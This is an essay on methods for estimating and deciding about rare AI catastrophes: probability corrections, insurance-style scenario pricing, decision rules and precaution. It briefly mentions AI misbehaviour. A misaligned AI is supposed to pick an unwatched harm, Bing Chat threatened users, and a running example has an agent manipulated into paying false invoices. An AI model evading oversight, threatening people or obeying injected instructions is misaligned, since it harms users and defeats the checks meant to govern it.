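Very low estimates need a correction of their own. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability of a disaster X is

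P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) ≈ (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would change nothing that mattered.

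Experts have made mistakes of this size. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release energy equivalent to about six megatons of TNT, but it released fifteen. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

The correction affects the low end of a range much more than the high end. If the town's analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that her four steps misdescribe the threat, and a 10% chance of a theft if they do, her lowest estimate rises from 0.05% to about 0.55%, while her highest falls only from 21.6% to 21.0%. The range narrows from 432-fold to about 38-fold, almost entirely because she has raised a lowest estimate that was unjustifiably low.

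The extra numbers are harder to find. People can use a field's past errors, such as the 1975 reactor study's underestimate of core damage, to estimate how often its arguments are flawed. The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate, because it is the chance of disaster when the best available reasoning has failed. Someone who simply picks a large number for it can make any activity look dangerous. The symmetry tests for bare possibilities are a useful check, since an unknown flaw in an argument for acting may be matched by one in the argument for not acting.

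Adding a second argument based on different evidence helps more than refining the first. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Two calculations that share an assumption do not give this protection.

### The reasonable worst case

Governments have to plan for rare events even when no one trusts the probability estimates. The British government publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment, that places each sudden risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. It plots each risk as a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after planners have discounted highly unlikely variations.

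For the town, a reasonable worst case might be a thief who sends fifty invoices of 990 dollars before the town reconciles its accounts, and takes 49,500 dollars. The bank could also fail on the same day, but including that would make the scenario useless for planning. The likelihood on the grid is the chance of this specific scenario, not of the whole category. A single theft of 990 dollars is more likely, so anyone who reads the figure as the chance of any theft will underestimate the town's risk.

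Officials can use historical records and scientific models to assess accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts, they judge whether anyone intends such an attack, whether those people are capable of it, and how vulnerable the targets are. The 2023 edition looks two years ahead for malicious risks and five years for the rest, presumably because attackers' plans change faster than the conditions behind other risks. Both kinds appear on the same grid, so readers have to adjust for the different time spans. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year when spread over two years, but about 1% a year over five.

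Its likelihood scale has five bands, divided at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Broad bands suit rough estimates, but the town's estimate is so uncertain that it would span four of them, from the lowest to the second highest. Officials who had to place the threat on the grid would have to pick one of four squares, and the finished grid would not show that the other three were possible. The 2023 edition avoided this problem for AI in general by classing it as a *chronic* risk, a continuing challenge that is not placed on the grid.

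The inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 found a more serious weakness: planners had worked mainly from one reasonable worst case, an influenza pandemic. They had paid too little attention to diseases that spread differently or to ways of preventing the worst case. In 2024 the inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Planners would risk the same mistake with an AI register that listed only one cyberattack and one engineered virus.

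### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, deducing it from a well-tested theory, or relying on personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters can only rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement alone does not justify a government restricting what people may do.

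Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. The usual scoring rules make the problem worse. Under the *Brier score*, a forecaster who says q when the true probability is p receives an average extra penalty of (q − p)². Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is one in ten thousand adds only about 0.0001, although it exaggerates the danger a hundredfold, so a forecaster could make this second error for years and keep an excellent score.

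This is a strong argument about extinction, and it also applies to much of the Delphi study. It is weaker for fraud or ransomware, where past events can be counted and estimates checked against each year's losses. Murray and colleagues give the best defence of publishing uncertain numbers, which is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a threat "serious" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold without knowing it. But a government could accept that numbers help experts argue and still refuse to base a law on them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Decisions still depend on a probability even if nobody states it, since an official who spends nothing on a threat is acting as if its probability were small.

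American security officials had scored terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that these three quantities are not independent, because attackers look for targets that are vulnerable and valuable.

To see how this misleads, suppose a thief will attack one of two towns, with an 80% chance of success in the first and 70% in the second. An analyst who treats the choice as a coin toss puts the chance of a theft at 75%. If the first town then improves its checks until a thief would succeed only 5% of the time, her estimate falls to 37.5%, and the money looks well spent. But a thief who knows both towns would have attacked the first before the improvement and will attack the second after it, so the real chance falls only from 80% to 70%.

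Gerald Brown and Cox took the argument further in 2011. The probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows, so even a careful expert who knows different things may estimate it badly. Her estimate can also change the outcome. If officials announce that a target is unlikely to be attacked and move its guards elsewhere, they give attackers a reason to choose it.

One reply is to calculate the attacker's choice instead of assuming it. The analyst lists the targets, works out which would look best to someone with the attacker's aims and knowledge, and repeats this whenever the defences change. This works well for the two towns, but less well when nobody knows what the attackers want. It can also lead the analyst to overestimate attackers, since real criminals are often lazy or badly informed.

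The objection also has less force when the threat comes from many opportunists rather than a single determined enemy. Thousands of criminals adapt to new defences too, but their combined behaviour is regular enough for security companies to predict which software flaws they are likely to exploit. The objection barely applies to some steps in a split, such as how often the town's agent obeys a particular hidden instruction, which a tester can measure without knowing anything about thieves. The chance that a thief will try is the estimate most likely to change once the town acts on it, so the analyst should keep it separate from the others and revise it whenever the defences change.

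## Having underwriters price imagined disasters

Splitting a threat into steps gives estimates only for the scenarios somebody has chosen to split. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to keep adding new scenarios. One team would write detailed stories about disasters that have never happened. A separate team of underwriters, who decide which risks an insurance company covers and at what price, would then estimate each disaster's likelihood and cost.

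### How a round works

The process runs in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. An agency writes one disaster scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a set period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines both kinds of estimate into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimates, then starts again with another scenario.

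The agency could be an insurer, a charity or a government body. Its total covers observed and imagined threats but not unimagined ones. It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually, because Carpenter and colleagues model only sudden losses.

A scenario has to set out the events in order, who or what acts at each point, and the surrounding circumstances. Take the payment agent that a thousand towns have bought. A thief finds wording that makes it pay false invoices. On the Friday before a holiday he sends every town fifty invoices for 990 dollars each, and nobody notices until Tuesday. The towns lose

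1,000 × 50 × 990 = 49.5 million dollars

An underwriter can use this scenario because it specifies the number of victims, the payment limit and the delay. Carpenter and colleagues contrast such scenarios with the vague questions on most prediction markets, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before a certain date. They also want each scenario to include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the loss. Here, the agent's supplier could have suspended payments everywhere as soon as one town reported a theft.

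### The terrorism data call

The precedent comes from terrorism insurance. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with a 2002 law creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the government pays part of the cost of very large attacks. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers have had to answer a yearly information request, known as a data call, since 2017. Every call since then has included a question about an imagined attack. The scenario changes each year, according to the Federal Register notice of the latest call (2026).

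In 2024, the U.S. Treasury described a hypothetical radiological attack in Atlanta and asked insurers to calculate what they would owe under their existing policies, and how much of that would fall to them, the government and their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). The answers in the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) add up to about $10.1 billion. The 2025 scenario, set in Newark, came to about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on the cloud services they support, and came to about $14.6 billion. Cyber losses made up $12.9 billion of that, so an estimate of the physical damage alone would have missed most of the cost.

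These totals are lower than the full damage because they cover only insured losses. Small insurers don't have to answer the scenario question, and the Treasury usually leaves out liability claims, which by one estimate made up 12% of insured losses from September 11.

The data call also didn't cover how likely the Atlanta attack was, so it is a precedent only for the easier half of the proposal, estimating losses. An insurer knows which buildings it covers and for how much, so it can work out what it would owe if a given district became unusable. Its records are much less help in estimating how often people will attempt an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

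### What an analyst misses by not speculating

Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard insurance model, the *compound Poisson process*, in which disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss is then

expected yearly loss = event rate × mean loss

They compare the underwriters with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and happens to notice only a share π of the imagined events. She counts π of the expected loss and misses the rest:

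missed loss = (1 − π) × event rate × mean loss

Suppose the underwriters think a certain kind of AI disaster would happen once in fifty years on average (a rate of 0.02 a year) and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion a year. If π is 0.3, the analyst counts $0.3 billion of this and misses $0.7 billion. When there are several kinds of disaster, the missed amounts add up.

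The analyst in this model underestimates how often disasters happen, but not necessarily how bad each one is. She also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If each disaster costs $50 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $7.1 billion on the underwriters' figures and $3.9 billion on hers. If the underwriters are right, an insurer that relied on her figures would set aside too little money for a bad year.

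Speculation is worth less if the analyst would have learned about the dangers anyway. If news reports and conversations with coworkers raised π to 0.6, she would miss only $0.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the largest gains in the early rounds. They advise continuing as long as the next scenario is likely to be worth more than it costs to write and price.

### Whether the missing money is really missing

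Carpenter and colleagues call the missed amount the analyst's "bias", but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, not the true expected loss. Suppose the real rate is 0.002 a year, a tenth of what the underwriters think. The true expected loss is then $0.1 billion. The underwriters are too high by $0.9 billion and the analyst by only $0.2 billion, yet the formula still gives her a bias of $0.7 billion. Carpenter and colleagues rule out this case with a stated assumption that the analyst can't estimate the imagined risks better than the speculators can. The analyst's lower total follows almost automatically from the set-up, since she counts only some of the risks that the underwriters count.

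They do allow for mistakes in the imagined losses, but assume that these average out to zero, making the total less precise without pushing it up or down. That is reasonable if twenty underwriters make unrelated errors, but not if they all use the same software and it underestimates losses by 40%. The total will then be 40% too low however many scenarios they price.

Commercial pressure could also bias the estimates. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* quotes an unnamed modeller who told the Financial Times that insurers will generally buy the model that "produces a lower loss estimate", since it lets them sell more policies. This is one person's view of the market for natural-disaster models, but the incentive is plausible. Firms that want to sell AI insurance have the opposite incentive. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*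 (2026) describes a report from one such firm, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Some people in the industry called the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Without a real disaster to compare the estimates with, it is hard to tell whether they are too low or too high.

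Overlapping scenarios cause a different error, double counting. Suppose one writer describes an attack that shuts down a large cloud provider, and another describes hospitals losing their records because a cloud provider has failed. If underwriters price each at $1 billion a year and both scenarios describe the same event, the agency will report $2 billion instead of $1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues note that probabilities can be added only if the events don't overlap, but their procedure doesn't check for overlap. The problem would get worse with every round, as writers run out of new ideas and produce variations on old ones.

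The model also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that real ones may cluster or trigger each other. Suppose two disasters each have a 2% chance of happening in a year and would each cost $50 billion. The expected annual loss is $2 billion whether or not they are connected. But the chance of losing $100 billion in one year is 0.04% if they are independent and 2% if they always happen together. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could make losses accumulate across different types of insurance, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth for some scenarios.

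### Anxious writers and cool underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if the people involved are too frightened. They define a *red line event* as one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. Suppose a regulator would step in at an expected loss of $5 billion a year, and the writers describe a disaster costing $500 billion, ten times the earlier loss. If the underwriters keep the annual rate at 0.02, the expected loss rises to $10 billion a year and crosses the line. If they judge that such an extreme event would happen only once in a thousand years, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, which is below the line.

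Carpenter and colleagues concede that when writers and underwriters are both too anxious, the analyst who never speculates may do better, because she may never have heard of the scenario. They think false alarms are more likely in early rounds, when one extreme story has more influence on the total. The main reason for keeping the two groups apart is that when only the writers are too anxious, the underwriters can correct them by giving the story a very low probability.

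The correction works only if the underwriters lower the probability enough. In the example, they would have to cut it at least tenfold just to stop the expected loss from rising. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, but don't explain how they would do so. Insurers have practice at this with hurricanes, where they can check their estimates against a century of storms, but they have no such record for AI disasters.

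The other extension, *mitigation*, uses the turning points in a story to find ways to prevent the loss. In the invoice scenario, the supplier might build an emergency stop that suspends payments in every town at once. This would help the towns even if the underwriters had badly misjudged the chance of the theft. This benefit alone may justify writing the story, although a group could also get it from a pre-mortem without any underwriters.

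These extensions only partly answer the objections. The discussion of anxiety drops the assumption that errors average out to zero and allows for the possibility that speculators are further from the truth than someone who ignores the scenario. But the remedy relies on underwriters having sound judgement, which is the point in doubt. Mitigation makes the estimates less important without making them more accurate, and neither extension deals with double counting.

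Publishing the scenarios is also risky. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could learn from them, and that a misaligned AI system might choose a harm nobody had written about because nobody would be watching for it. They suggest keeping some of the work private, but then outsiders couldn't check that part for overlaps or exaggeration.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

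Each event added to a story, like each step added to a threat, makes the whole less likely. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake known as the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability on average, although any flood caused by a California earthquake is also a flood in North America. Naming a cause made the flood easier to imagine.

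The effect on a disaster estimate can be large. Suppose there is a 2% chance this year that an attack will shut down a big cloud provider for a week. In a quarter of such attacks AI agents do most of the work, and a fifth of those begin with a bribed employee. The chance of the full story is

0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.001

or 0.1%. An underwriter who has read ten gripping pages about the employee and his debts might put it at 3%. With a loss of $50 billion, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion a year instead of $50 million.

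Separating the writers from the underwriters should help somewhat, because a writer who has spent a month on a story has probably grown attached to it and will find it hard to call it nearly impossible. But the people in the flood experiment made the mistake even though they hadn't written the descriptions they judged. An underwriter who reads a vivid story is exposed to the same effect.

Changing the order of the questions would probably help more. Underwriters could estimate the chance of the broad category, here any week-long shutdown of a big cloud provider, before they see the story. They could then use the story only to estimate the loss, where detail is useful. This is also the only step where detail has statistical value in Carpenter and colleagues' model, because longer stories reduce the error in the imagined losses. The story must be typical of its category. If it describes the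 worst shutdown its writers can think of, multiplying the loss it describes by the chance of any shutdown will exaggerate the risk, so the agency would need several stories of differing severity for each category.

### A federal exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) that the American government run a yearly exercise like the terrorism data call, but for catastrophic AI risk. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, was also the lead author of the 2025 paper. The article points out that organisations such as RAND already run war games about AI disasters, but these don't produce systematic estimates of the losses. Insurers have the statisticians and computers to produce them.

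The government can also require insurers to take part. The article cites an estimate that more than 700 companies answered the terrorism data call in 2017. By comparison, 57 underwriting firms took part in the 2023 disaster exercises of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The terrorism programme's outlays are only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The most serious objection the article considers is that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, so a question about one city would be a poor model for it. The article responds that the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic would resemble damage insurers already study, whether or not AI was involved. It also notes that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and argues that nobody can know what is feasible for AI without trying.

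The first reply is convincing about losses. The comparison with terrorism is weaker, because that market has had government support since 2002. In 2025 the government would have paid 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible, with a $100 billion cap on the whole programme. The U.S. Treasury reports that people in the industry credit the programme with keeping terrorism cover available and affordable. The market's success is therefore not good evidence that insurers learned to judge how likely attacks are.

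The article also claims that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because it gives less weight to the least plausible disasters. An exercise that copied the terrorism data call couldn't do this, because it would collect only loss estimates. Insurers would report a very large loss for a nearly impossible disaster without giving its probability, which could easily frighten people more. The government would have to add a question about likelihood, and surveying many insurers would improve those answers less than it improves the loss figures. Each company knows its own policies, so 700 answers give a fuller total of losses than 57. But if most of the companies rely on the same few commercial models, their 700 probability estimates would be closer to a few independent ones.

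Copying the question about policies in force would cause another problem, because so little AI insurance exists. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover that nobody sells. A disaster that ruined an AI developer might therefore cost insurers fairly little and look minor in the results. However, the report described by PYMNTS found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI lies in ordinary policies that don't mention it. An exercise could help companies find that exposure before a disaster happens.

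CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers also can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophes from the most advanced AI as a separate problem.

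The article seems to have drawn little published response. One reader commented beneath it that insurers had already done the calculation and refused the risk, adding that "One cannot insure what one cannot quantify." This objection applies to selling policies, and a company can estimate a loss without offering to cover it. But it does weaken the article's argument that underwriters are careful because they have money at stake, since they would have none at stake in a disaster they had declined to insure.

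If a government also asked underwriters how likely each disaster was, it could test their answers by including a few events whose frequency is well known, such as a hurricane of a given strength hitting Florida. It could then discard the estimates for imagined disasters from underwriters who did badly on the known events, though those who did well might still be poor judges of an AI catastrophe.

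## Choosing a response without a reliable probability

Officials usually have to respond to a threat before anyone knows whether the estimates of its likelihood are reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists, among the field's unsolved questions, how to decide when uncertainty is high and effects are hard to quantify. But officials can often estimate what each response would cost and how much it would save, and sometimes those estimates are enough to choose a response.

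Consider a county that uses the same kind of payment agent as the town, but for larger bills. A theft this year would cost it a million dollars. The county can wait and do nothing, or it can pay for weekly audits that would catch a theft halfway through. It can also take full precaution by having a clerk check each day's payments before the bank sends them, which would save four-fifths of the money. In thousands of dollars, the options look like this:

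| Option | Cost of the measure | Loss if a theft happens | Total if a theft happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 500 | 502 |
| Full precaution | 10 | 200 | 210 |

If *p* is the chance of a theft this year, the expected losses are

waiting: 1,000p

monitoring: 2 + 500p

full precaution: 10 + 200p

The *break-even probability* is the likelihood above which a precaution is worth its cost:

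break-even probability = extra cost / loss avoided

Waiting is best if the probability of the threat is below 0.4%, monitoring is best from there to about 2.7%, and full precaution is best above that. Monitoring costs 2 more than waiting and avoids a loss of 500, so the first threshold is 2/500. Full precaution costs another 8 and avoids another 300, so the second is 8/300.

So the county only needs to know where the likelihood lies relative to those two figures. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when people can put limits on what they don't know. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, even if they can't say which benefits are more likely.

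The county's limits are too wide for this. If the likelihood could be anywhere from 0.05% to 21.6%, the range the town's analyst estimated for her own agent, each option is best for some part of it. Averaging the two ends doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is 10.8%, which favours precaution, while the geometric mean, a common choice for a range this wide, is about 1%, which favours monitoring.

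### Worst cases and regrets

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The county's worst outcomes are 1,000, 502 and 210, so it would choose full precaution.

People using *minimax regret* choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse its result is than the best result any option would have given in that scenario.

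| Option | Regret if a theft happens | Regret if none does | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 790 | 0 | 790 |
| Monitoring | 292 | 2 | 292 |
| Full precaution | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This rule also leads to full precaution, which seems sensible when the clerk costs so little. But suppose the daily checks delay payments so much that suppliers raise their prices, bringing the full cost of precaution to 150. Its worst outcome is now 350, still better than 502, so a county that follows maximin would choose it. It would do so even if the chance of a theft were one in a million, when spending $150,000 would reduce the expected loss by 80 cents. The county would keep choosing precaution until its cost passed 302.

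At this price, precaution has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a theft is above about 49%. The probability range, which didn't help with the choice before, is now useful because even its upper end, 21.6%, is far too low to justify the clerk.

Minimax regret gives some weight to wasted money, but when precaution costs 150 it still selects precaution, whose maximum regret is 150, compared with 152 for monitoring. Once the cost passes 151, it selects monitoring. A weakness of the rule is that adding an option it would never select can change its choice among the others. Suppose a new proposal would let the agent pay much larger bills, saving 10 in staff time but losing 1,500 in a theft. The proposal is far too risky to be selected, but adding it to the list raises every other option's regret by 10 in a year without a theft. Precaution's maximum regret rises to 160, above monitoring's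 152, so the rule now selects monitoring.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices even when the stakes are clear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, failed treatment totals −17, which is worse than −12, so leaving the lake alone is better under maximin. Treating it is better under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it. Hansson considers leaving it alone the precautionary choice because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. People who agree that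 officials should "be cautious" may therefore disagree about what officials should do.

### When the worst case should decide

The many versions of the *precautionary principle* require quite different things. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement goes further. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

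The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version is more precise. He imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would take the second. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argues that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
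- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The threats are realistic.

At a cost of 10, the county could argue that it meets all four conditions if losing a million dollars would close its schools. At 150, it clearly cares about the money, so it fails the second condition. Sunstein thinks the argument usually fails on this condition. People hardly need a philosophical rule to decide to avoid a catastrophe when they can do so for almost nothing, and in most real disputes the precaution is expensive. He writes that avoiding every worst case of AI would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety.

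In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but described four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify preventing the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or extremely bad, so maximin adds little. The other two arise when nobody can assign probabilities and when very bad outcomes are unusually likely compared with merely bad ones. Even then, he advises caution if prevention is very costly or would eliminate very large gains.

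His 2024 article reduces the choice to two questions: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should probably allow the technology. Officials can often answer both questions without a probability, though they need a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another.

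People disagree about the answers for the largest AI threats. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty under which countries would stop work that materially advances AI towards superintelligence. If the danger is real and countries refuse to sign, humanity could go extinct. If the danger isn't real and they halt development, they forgo economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or that break the terms. A supporter can say that no benefit compares with survival, which would satisfy Gardiner's second condition. An opponent can reply that people who die for lack of a medicine also lose everything, and that the comparison only applies if extinction is a realistic outcome.

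Supporters of precaution do require a threat to be plausible. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) says a threat must meet a minimum standard of plausibility before the severity of the harm can lower the amount of evidence needed to act. Otherwise, anyone could demand a ban by describing a terrible enough harm. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G telephone networks damage health. It has no credible scientific basis, so it fails this test however many people use the networks. He also wants the response to be proportionate to the threat's plausibility and severity, which maximin alone would not ensure.

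A less extreme form of caution is to keep the range of probabilities and use its worst end. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes this as ambiguity aversion, in which people who can't assign sharp probabilities decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. At 21.6%, the county's expected losses are 216 for waiting, 110 for monitoring and 53 for precaution. If precaution costs 150, its expected loss rises to 193 and monitoring becomes the best choice. The county would therefore hire the clerk at the lower cost but not at 150, which seems about right. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to defend the 21.6%, and a frightened analyst could raise it.

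Unlisted dangers are harder to include. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between a well-understood option and one that is open to "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, counting only the known risks makes the second option look better than it is. The paper's method adds a residual state for everything nobody has listed and gives it a weight, which isn't a probability but is no easier to choose. Suppose the known states have full weight and the safe option's largest regret in them is 10, while an unlisted disaster could make the risky option 1,000 worse than the safe one. Minimax regret then favours the safe option if the residual state's weight is above 1%.

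### Options that do acceptably in many futures

Researchers associated with RAND did much to develop *robust decision-making*. Analysts using this method start with the options and test each one in many possible futures, usually with a computer, instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best option for it. They look for futures in which an option does badly and try to improve that option. They aim for one that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is rarely the best.

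A small version for the county compares expected losses at four likelihoods.

| Chance of a theft | Waiting | Monitoring | Precaution costing 10 | Precaution costing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 150.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 12 | 152 |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 20 | 160 |
| 21.6% | 216 | 110 | 53.2 | 193.2 |

With the cheap clerk, precaution is at most about 10 worse than the best option, while monitoring can be 57 worse and waiting 163 worse. If precaution costs 150, monitoring is the robust choice because it is at most 2 worse than the best option.

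A proper analysis would vary the other figures too. Suppose the clerk gets bored and misses more than expected, so that a theft costs 600 under precaution instead of 200. Monitoring is then better than precaution at every likelihood, because it costs less to run and the county loses less in a theft. The county could spend months improving its estimate of the likelihood, even though its choice depends at least as much on whether a clerk would read the list of payments.

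The analysis can also suggest a better option. Weekly audits do badly when a thief takes everything in one afternoon, so the county could add a two-day hold on the first payment to any new account. But as with hypothetical retrospection, the result depends on which futures people include. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable, and the method often leaves officials with trade-offs rather than one best option.

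### Tying a safeguard to a trigger

In an *if-then commitment*, people agree in advance to adopt a particular safeguard if a chosen indicator appears. For example, the town could agree to have a clerk approve every payment once a test attack succeeds.

Waiting for more evidence can save money. Suppose the county thinks the chance of a theft this year is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Taking the precaution now has an average expected loss of 20.1. If a quick test could show which figure was right, the county would wait in the first case, for an expected loss of 1, and take the precaution in the second, for an expected loss of 30. The average would be 15.5, so the test is worth up to 4.6, assuming it is perfectly accurate and no thief arrives while it is running.

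The trigger has to come early enough for people to put the safeguard in place. Suppose a model becomes dangerous to water companies when it can complete 40 of 100 attack tasks, the number it can complete doubles every six months, and the companies need a year to fix their software. The trigger should then be

40 / 2² = 10 tasks

A trigger at 40 tasks would leave the companies exposed for a year. If the number of tasks doubled every four months, the trigger would have to be set at 5 tasks. A trigger this early will cause more false alarms, which is one drawback of a slow safeguard.

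*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes related recommendations for governments: the capacity to act early and to expand what they do, rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. Capacity is easy to neglect, but a government that promises to inspect dangerous models can't do so if it employs no inspectors.

A commitment to delay a release if testing finds a chosen warning sign gives a company another reason to stop testing early, so someone outside the company should run the test. Even then, the commitment fails if the threat develops without producing that sign.

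### Reversible and multi-purpose measures

Some precautions are worth taking even if the threat is imaginary. Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which bring other benefits if they don't fulfil their main purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a measure against climate change that also reduces a local environmental problem.

The county's clerk would probably also catch ordinary mistakes, such as bills the agent has paid twice. If that saves 8 a year, the net cost of precaution falls from 10 to 2, the same as monitoring. Precaution is then better than monitoring at any likelihood above zero, and better than waiting at any likelihood above 0.25%. If the clerk saves 10 or more, the county should hire her even if it thinks no thief will attack the agent. A measure with other benefits can therefore be worth taking without settling how likely the threat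 is.

Reversible measures limit the loss from being wrong. If the county hires the clerk for a year and learns that the threat is negligible, it has spent 10. If it has signed a five-year contract at the same rate, it must pay 50. The same reasoning favours delaying the release of a model's weights, because a developer can't recall them once they are released. Temporary measures can also have irreversible effects, however. People can die if a delay holds up a medicine, and a company that closes during a temporary ban may not reopen when the ban ends.

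Sunstein cites American government guidance that suggested deferring a decision when data are lacking, but also warned that delay and further study have costs. He points out that the lack of information that made officials want to wait may also prevent them from calculating those costs. Cheap, reversible protection during the delay partly addresses this problem.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

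People disagree about how much evidence governments should demand before they regulate AI, which is a practical version of the evidence dilemma. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that "highly committal" measures should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. This argument is strong when a measure is expensive. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks.

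Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining how its Bing Chat came to threaten some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. A new kind of harm leaves no record until it first occurs. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

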